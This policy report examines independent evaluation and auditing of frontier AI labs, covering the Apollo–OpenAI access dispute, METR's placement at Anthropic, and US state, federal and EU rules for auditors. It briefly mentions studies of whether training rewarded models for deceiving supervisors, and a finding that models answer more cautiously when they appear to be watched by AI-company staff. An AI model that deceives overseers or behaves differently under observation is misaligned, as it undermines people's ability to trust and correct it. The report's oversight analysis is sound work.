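Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar objection to METR's team at Anthropic, which is the same size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed the arrangement but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents it can now read. He also thinks Anthropic's comparison with banks weakens the company's case, because large banks have far bigger teams of examiners. JPMorgan's team in 2012 was insufficient despite being more than ten times the size of METR's.

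METR's team may have more time, because reports of its arrangement give no end date. If its six people stayed for a year, they would provide 72 person-months of work and spend a smaller share of their time learning how the company works.

### The December dispute

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of a single model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' aims, according to Infobae.

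Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including its transcripts and monitors, and could talk to staff, and that Apollo could ask for more access. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating.

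Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, calling Apollo's access "insufficient" for what it has to check and less than OpenAI had announced. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

Chen's reply confirms much of the complaint. In November OpenAI had said that Apollo's first stage would cover "selected public and unreleased models", but Chen described one training run. They still disagree about whether that run is the starting point, as Chen says, or the limit, as Meinke fears. Neither has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI hasn't explained which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

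One large run is a reasonable place to begin testing the first claim. Apollo would have an important finding if the records showed that OpenAI had rewarded the model for deceiving its supervisors. If Apollo found no such rewards, its conclusion would cover only that part of training, because the incentive might have come from an earlier or later stage or from training another model. Apollo would learn almost nothing about the third claim, which it would need records of how employees use OpenAI's models to test.

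The November terms Apollo had accepted limit its access to agreed claims, particular models and fixed periods, and OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI can fairly say Apollo never had a contract for unlimited access. But OpenAI had also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the terms and limits of its work, so Chen's complaint about Meinke going public is weaker than it would be against an ordinary contractor. An evaluator who waited for the final report would have no chance of getting the missing access in time.

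### Reasons for the limits

AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times. The worry is plausible, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR could reduce the risk by using separate teams that don't discuss the two companies' methods with each other. Hackers could also steal information from evaluators, as METR's troubles with hackers earlier in the year suggest.

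These risks justify some of OpenAI's terms better than others. Working on OpenAI's own equipment makes it harder to copy a model's weights or code, and places little burden on the evaluator. Redaction can keep a secret out of a public report. Letting OpenAI choose whom Apollo may question does much less for security, since an approved engineer may know as many secrets as an unapproved one. It also lets OpenAI steer evaluators away from its most critical employees, even if it never does so.

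OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no industry standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic also said in September that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The lack of standards explains why terms differ so much between agreements, but not why OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because there were no standards when he made it either. Anthropic had the same kinds of secrets to protect and no more guidance, but agreed to give METR wider access. It took that risk with only one organisation, while OpenAI was admitting four at once.

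The critics sometimes ask for more than their own standard requires. Korbak complained that OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks, but Apollo doesn't need every file in the company to study subversion. METR made a more practical proposal in October, asking for the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". By that standard, Apollo's six people should be compared with the OpenAI researchers who work on the same four claims, and who could presumably look at more than one training run.

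OpenAI and Apollo could clear up much of the dispute by publishing a list of what Apollo asked for, what it received and what OpenAI refused. The list could describe each item in general terms without revealing code or training methods. Apollo has promised to report the questions it couldn't assess, but neither company has given a date for the final report.

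## Rules for auditors in state law, the White House accord and the EU, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Apollo could disagree about access in December because no American law specified what OpenAI had to show an evaluator. Illinois is the only US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. A bill in Congress would go much further. The EU relies on a voluntary code backed by its own power to test models, and the White House has mostly left the matter to the companies.

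### Illinois and California

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The following year's SB 53 did not include audits. Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large.

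According to Cooley, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and reports any material departures. The auditor must have relevant expertise, be free of certain conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Frontier AI has no agreed auditing standards yet, so the first auditors may have to borrow them from other fields. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

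Much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. If the developer promised in its framework that staff would review a tenth of all alerts about a model's behaviour, an auditor could confirm that they did so without asking whether a tenth was enough. A bad report carries no automatic penalty, though the attorney general could use it to seek a fine for breaking the law. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to consider how legal privilege applies to an audit, which may lead developers that follow the advice to show auditors less.

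California has started with rules for auditors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for private "independent verification organisations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that he also gave an expert group until November to recommend whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

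A public registry lists who claims to be an auditor, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, according to CNBC (2026). Neither law appears to require developers to have an audit, which may have made the bills easier to support.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July text sorts developers into three groups (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

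- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need continuing assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

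*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would be in the top group. Because the audit thresholds include revenue, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would be exempt from both kinds of audit, even if its model were as capable as any other.

The yearly audit, like the Illinois one, checks whether a developer follows its framework. The licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough, so it could fail a developer that follows a weak one. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

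That standard would be very hard to apply. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of mass death, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would have a strong incentive to hire the one who gave more weight to the benefits.

Both the auditor and the verifier would have a right to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. If Apollo had been OpenAI's licensed verifier under such a law, it could have relied on that right rather than on what OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI could still have disputed what was reasonably necessary, but a court might have settled the dispute, and Apollo's report would have had to describe any material limit on access. Developers could require confidentiality and other security measures. For the yearly audit, these could include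 working on the premises and a ban on taking notes.

Neither the yearly auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result. It isn't clear that these rules would exclude a firm like Accenture, which sells services based on Claude but doesn't necessarily own part of Anthropic. A licensed verifier would face a stricter test, because it would have to show the Commerce Department that it was independent of the AI industry.

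Under the bill, developers would still choose their own auditors and verifiers and could pay them. The pollution trial in Gujarat suggests that this is the bill's weakest point. The Commerce Department could order a second assessment to check the first one's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated readings, but the bill doesn't require officials to repeat a set share of assessments.

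### What would follow a bad report

If a verifier found that a developer's monitoring missed a third of the places where employees use its newest model, the verifier would send its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Commerce Department a summary that included this verdict. It would also have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. If officials thought a redaction was too broad, the under secretary could review it.

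A finding that the plan was inadequate wouldn't stop the model. Under the July text, the developer must respond to recommendations, but the Commerce Department is left to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. Until it writes those rules, the main risks to the developer would be bad publicity and closer official scrutiny.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last at most 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger remained. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Gaps in monitoring would probably not count as an emergency without other evidence of danger. Many serious findings would therefore have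 consequences only if the department's rules provided for them.

The maximum penalty for ordinary violations, such as denying a verifier access, is $1 million per violation per day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the penalty for a long time. A court could also order the company to comply, which would probably matter more.

Verifiers would have good reason to report problems. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer ignored. But the bill would make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

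Some immunity is probably necessary, since a small nonprofit couldn't insure itself against claims for billions of dollars. But the victims of a careless AI verifier would have to rely on the department to punish it, whereas investors can sue a financial auditor who carelessly misses a fraud.

### A bill under reconstruction

The July text would have stopped states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It might have ended Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place, though lawyers could dispute whether "new" covers a law already passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised this part of the bill and pointed out that employees had no way to report violations.

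Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The bill would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November.

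Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will probably have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes the House will pass the Republicans' summer AI bill before the new Congress meets. The article describes a bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't do, so he may have meant a broader proposal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

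### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. CNBC reports that the accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) adds that the accord also calls for internal auditors and leaves room for future regulation.

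The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could hire a friendly consultant for a week, publish nothing and still say it had an external auditor. Evaluators can cite the accord when a company resists admitting them, and OpenAI mentioned it when announcing its November agreements. But OpenAI had publicly promised to admit evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, so the accord can't have contributed much to those agreements.

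### The EU's code and the AI Office's powers

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must test each model with systemic risk themselves and, with two exceptions, must also have qualified outside evaluators test it.

The first is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been fully assessed. This saves evaluators from repeating months of work for a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, and it could overlook a danger that comes from the new model's differences.

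The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting to look early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage makes it easier to release a model without outside tests. A developer might also get no applicants because it offered poor terms.

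Under the Code, outside evaluators must know the risk they are testing for, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect the developer's secrets. These conditions screen for competence more than for independence. The developer must send the AI Office any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose them. If it used none, it must show that one of the exceptions applied. The Code requires outside tests of models, whereas the Illinois audit examines the company and may involve no new tests.

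Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office.

1. The AI Office demands documents and other information from the developer.
2. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An independent scientific panel that advises the Office can prompt this by issuing an alert.
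3. The developer must provide access through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
4. The Commission can tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model or have the developer withdraw it from the EU market.

A developer that refuses access risks the same fines as one that fails to report an incident. The Commission's investigations of large technology companies often take years, so four months is too little time to judge how well these powers work. The powers' biggest weakness is that they may not cover models a developer uses only internally, such as the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

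In the table, the FRONTIER Act entries describe the July text, and a question mark means that Cooley's summary doesn't give the term.

| Rule | Right of access | Test of independence | What the public gets | Who gets the full report | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | ? | No specified conflicts of interest | Summary and redacted report | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
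| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | What is "reasonably necessary" | No financial interest; pay doesn't depend on result | Summary and redacted report | Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | What is "reasonably necessary" | Independence from the AI industry | Summary and redacted report | Commerce Department; US attorney general on request | As above; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
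| White House accord | None | "Independent", without a definition | Nothing required | Nobody | None |
| EU Code, outside evaluation | Enough for the agreed tests | Mainly skill, security and confidentiality | A summary from the developer, if needed to manage the risk | AI Office, if confidentiality allows | None under the Code; fines under the AI Act |
| AI Office's own tests | Interfaces and source code | Officials or experts they appoint | Nothing required | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market |

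The FRONTIER Act needs consistent rules on who sees the yearly audit. Two clauses give the under secretary only a redacted report, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

The AI Office has the strongest powers now in force, but it isn't required to use them regularly. A licensed American verifier would report at least every six months, whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

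### Too few auditors, and the question of who pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, five very large developers would together need at least ten verifiers' reports and five audits a year. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. If it placed six people at each of those companies, as it has at Anthropic, it would need 30 people, most of its staff.

Organisations that test AI models are raising money quickly. METR said in August that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. Vals AI, which tests how well models do particular kinds of work, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. Kevin Werbach, who heads an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school,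 still considers the field "not robust enough right now".

Money alone won't produce enough auditors with the right skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. He also wants auditors to spend their time with people, because even a million documents can be useless. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes his worry that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends. The July text doesn't limit how long a verifier may stay with one developer, whereas inspectors at nuclear plants must move on after seven years.

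A licence can show that auditors are qualified only if someone knows which methods work. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models answer more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Under the bill, the Commerce Department could license a verifier only if it found every part of the verifier's plan adequate to ensure that models meet the bill's standard. An official who applied that test honestly might have to reject every applicant, so the department would probably accept less certainty. It would be more realistic to require verifiers to state how often their methods catch known faults.

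Evaluators who depend on developers for work also have reason to avoid offending them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember behind both of the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds could shop for a generous rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators through a common pool, an idea Anthropic also supports, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

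A pool would work much better if its managers also assigned the evaluators, because a developer that chooses its own evaluator can still reward leniency. States already charge large developers for the cost of regulating them, so collecting the money should be manageable. Deciding who controls the pool would be harder. Developers would have too much influence if they ran it, while a government that disliked a finding could cut the budget, as the SEC did with the board that inspects financial auditors.

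Somebody also has to check the auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act would assign this to the Commerce Department, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were. The PCAOB-style body that Brundage and colleagues propose would be further from day-to-day politics. That distance is worth having, because CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department, reportedly lost one of its directors for political reasons. Siegel-Singh suggests the simpler check of having evaluators share their results so that others can find mistakes.

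### Protection for people who test without permission

Many useful tests don't need a contract, but people who run them take a legal risk. A researcher who gets round a chatbot's safeguards may break the company's terms of use and lose her account, and she might also worry about hacking laws. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing her, and it was written for computer security, so it may not cover tests for other kinds of harmful behaviour.

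In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who tested models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. They also wanted these researchers protected from account bans, which can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit.

The EU's Code gives outside evaluators some protection. After release, signatories must give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models for research on systemic risk, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators obey certain limits, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days. This protection depends on the company accepting the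 evaluator, so someone it turns away may not be protected.

The July FRONTIER Act text makes licensed verifiers immune from most lawsuits but doesn't protect unlicensed researchers. A safe harbour for these researchers would cost little, and it would help most with problems nobody thought to include in an auditor's contract. It would need firm limits, since an evaluator whose AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems could also claim good faith.

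### Who should do the checking

Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act, wants a competitive market of private verifiers licensed by the government. Private firms can pay salaries that attract specialists and can adopt a new test without waiting for an official rule. Competition also makes a developer less dependent on one organisation's judgement. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts that without government oversight verifiers might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. But a licence won't necessarily prevent this, since Arthur Andersen's accountants were licensed too.

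Government inspectors don't depend on developers for business, and they can see classified information about weapons and use legal powers against a company that refuses access. They are the best choice for questions that require classified knowledge, but governments would struggle to hire enough people for routine audits. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about a seventh of what METR raised in commitments in six months. Inspectors may also soften their findings if their superiors want the industry to grow faster. The most promising arrangement is probably for a public body to assign private auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. This would use the private auditors' skills and remove their main reason to please the company, but it would still require a public body that politicians couldn't easily pressure.

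Supporters of liability would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. A developer knows its own systems best, and if the damages were large enough it would look for dangers that no regulator had thought of. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe. He also favours compulsory insurance. An insurer would have its own money at stake and could charge careless developers more, as the insurer of nuclear operators does.

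Liability is most useful for accidents that are large enough to sue over but that the developer and its insurers can still afford. A catastrophe could cost more than they are worth, so the threat of making them pay for all of it isn't credible. Insurers also have few past losses from frontier models to base prices on, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. They would need something like an audit to decide whom to cover, so liability wouldn't replace auditors and could increase demand for them.

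The case for leaving the decision to the companies is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, does not support weak or purely voluntary audits, but he warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. Auditors may then struggle to persuade staff to make deeper changes. A law written now could also lock in methods that experts already doubt. METR's access at Anthropic, among the widest any outside evaluator had in 2026, came from a voluntary agreement. But Anthropic can end that agreement, and OpenAI was just as free to offer Apollo less access.
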